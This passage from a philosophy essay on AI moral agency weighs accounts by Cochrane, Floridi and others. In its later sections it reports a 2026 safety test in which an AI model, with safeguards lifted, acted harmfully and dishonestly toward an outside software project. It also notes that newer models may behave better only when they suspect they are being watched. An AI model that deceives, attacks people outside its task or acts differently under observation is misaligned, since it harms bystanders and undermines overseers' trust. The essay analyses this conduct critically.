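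Requiring the guarantee would also exclude human beings. A son who has to decide whether doctors should switch off his mother's ventilator may still be agonising when she dies, and he is a moral agent throughout. Nobody checks each choice against every moral commitment they have ever made, either. If a computer could in principle reproduce human reasoning, the theorem applies to people as much as to drones, and even if it couldn't, people would still lack the guarantee. Passamonti might reply that people stop deliberating and trust their intuitions, but a time limit can likewise end a machine's deliberation.

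### Goals of their own

The philosopher Tom Cochrane raises a more serious doubt in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He thinks of a mental state as a task that something performs to achieve a goal, so a system has a mind only if it has goals of its own. AI agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but Cochrane argues that these mean nothing apart from the aims of the people instructing them, just as running past a defender means nothing to a footballer who isn't trying to score. In his view, a real agent pursues goals because it cares about something, and living things care because they have to keep themselves alive.

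The pharmacy's agent fits this description well, since its aim of getting suppliers to deliver on time is really the hospital's. Yet the argument shows less about moral agency than it seems to, because people often do wrong in choosing the means to an end that somebody else set. A debt collector whose employer tells him to recover £500 may threaten the debtor's children. The threat makes sense only given the employer's aim, but it is still the collector's own act. Cochrane can correctly reply that the collector took the job for the sake of his own life, but we condemn the threat without first asking what he wanted the wages for.

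Having goals connected with staying alive also seems neither necessary nor sufficient for moral agency. Bacteria keep themselves alive without being moral agents, and a martyr acts on a goal that will kill him. Cochrane could reply that the martyr's capacity to care still originated in a living body. Caring may have begun that way, but Cochrane would need a further argument to show that it couldn't begin any other way.

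Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, set a standard that a machine could meet without being alive or sentient. They take it from John Rawls, for whom persons have two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is roughly the ability to care about fair terms of cooperation. The second is a capacity for a conception of the good, which is roughly the ability to have and revise a view of what is worth pursuing. This second power is close to what Cochrane finds missing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar agree that current language-model agents have neither power. They don't expect the powers to emerge on their own, but they think engineers might soon be able to build them in.

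They add that the powers must last, since Rawls attributes them to someone who exercises them over a whole life. A copy of a model that runs for a few minutes might conceivably feel something, but it is much less clear that it could be a person. The pharmacy's agent comes closer to meeting this requirement because it keeps notes, but anyone in the pharmacy can edit the file, so a sense of justice kept there could easily be altered or lost.

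Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri would say that none of the three descriptions of the pharmacy's agent can make it a moral agent. They accuse Floridi of moving from "at this level, the system is a moral agent" to "the system really is a moral agent". In their example, describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker doesn't give it a mind. They treat levels of abstraction as tools for organising what we know, which can't determine what kind of thing we are describing. They anticipate the charge that this is human-centred prejudice and answer it by distinguishing action from mere behaviour, as Johnson also did.

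The accusation is a good one, but Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri's own standard doesn't easily settle the case. They describe an AI system as reacting according to algorithms that somebody fixed in advance. That description fits a program that screens loan applications, but nobody fixed in advance that the pharmacy's agent would ask another hospital for help. We would naturally explain the request by saying that the agent believed the suppliers had run out and intended to find the drug elsewhere. They call such talk metaphorical. They may be right, but they would need to say what a real belief has that the agent's state lacks, and Semler argued that the missing feature can't be experience.

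### The test of July 2026

During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully towards a real software project. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks were off. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

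Floridi and Sanders can easily name the model as the source of the conduct, at least at a level that shows it pursuing the task over time, but they have more trouble saying what was bad about the conduct. Floridi holds agents accountable for morally good or bad outcomes, and the model apparently did no damage. He could answer that deceiving people pollutes the infosphere, but a mistaken message pollutes it just as much, and Anthropic didn't accuse the model of a mistake. Dishonesty normally involves meaning to mislead, and Floridi now denies that AI systems have intentions, so he would have to treat the word as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour.

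The standard account handles failed attempts better because it judges them by what the agent intended, but its defenders must then decide whether the model intended anything. On Powers's view, it might have, if internal states that represented its aim caused its actions in the normal way. Johnson would deny that it did and ask about the people involved, including how Anthropic trained the model and why the institute let it reach people who had no part in the test. Cochrane could say that the model's harmful sub-goal made sense only as a step in a task that people had set. Those people hadn't asked it to take that step, though, so their aims explain why it was working but don't show that they chose the harm.

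When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When it was asked separately, its answers often described such an attack as harmful. This tests responsiveness to reasons better than Porter's dilemmas do, because it compares the model's answers with its actions. Semler requires a moral agent to act on moral reasons as well as notice them. In this setting, the model could identify the reason against attacking, but that reason had no detectable effect on how often it attacked.

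That doesn't prove it was incapable of doing so. People also do things they know to be harmful, and we call them callous without denying that they are moral agents. To tell callousness from incapacity, we would want to know whether the same fact changes the model's conduct in other settings. Newer Claude models attacked less often, which is encouraging, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have given the victim more weight, or they may have behaved well because they thought they were being watched.

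Blame is less puzzling than these difficulties suggest. Himma would consider it pointless to censure the model unless it is conscious, and Floridi doesn't think that moral agents must be open to censure. But people trained the model, lifted its safeguards and connected it to the internet to find out what it would do. Its exact conduct may have surprised them, but the general danger could hardly have done so. They may have had good reasons for each decision, and whether they took enough care is an ordinary question about a risky experiment. Striano, in *Can Artificial Agents Act?*, compares blaming a system's makers for everything it does to blaming his parents and teachers for the article he is writing. The comparison fits this case less closely because the people running the model, unlike his parents, could have stopped it at any time.

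Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, warn that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", since this can shift blame from the developers to an opaque neural network. Calling the model dishonest could have that effect. But the description also helps engineers look for the fault, and a company can admit that its model behaved dishonestly and still take responsibility for making it.

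The accounts agree most about how to correct the agent, though its fixed weights complicate this. Of the sanctions Floridi proposed, isolation would help immediately. Deleting the agent's notes would do little, because a fresh copy has the same weights and, as the replays suggest, would probably behave the same way. Anthropic can retrain the model, and whoever uses it can limit what it can do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* recommends enforcing many important limits through small, trusted mechanisms around the model, without trying to verify the model itself. In the test, such a mechanism might have blocked any contact with outsiders until a person approved it.

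Someone could also tell the model that what it did was wrong. It might agree, apologise and behave better for the rest of the conversation. But the correction would not carry over to the next conversation unless the model kept a note or Anthropic used the episode in training.
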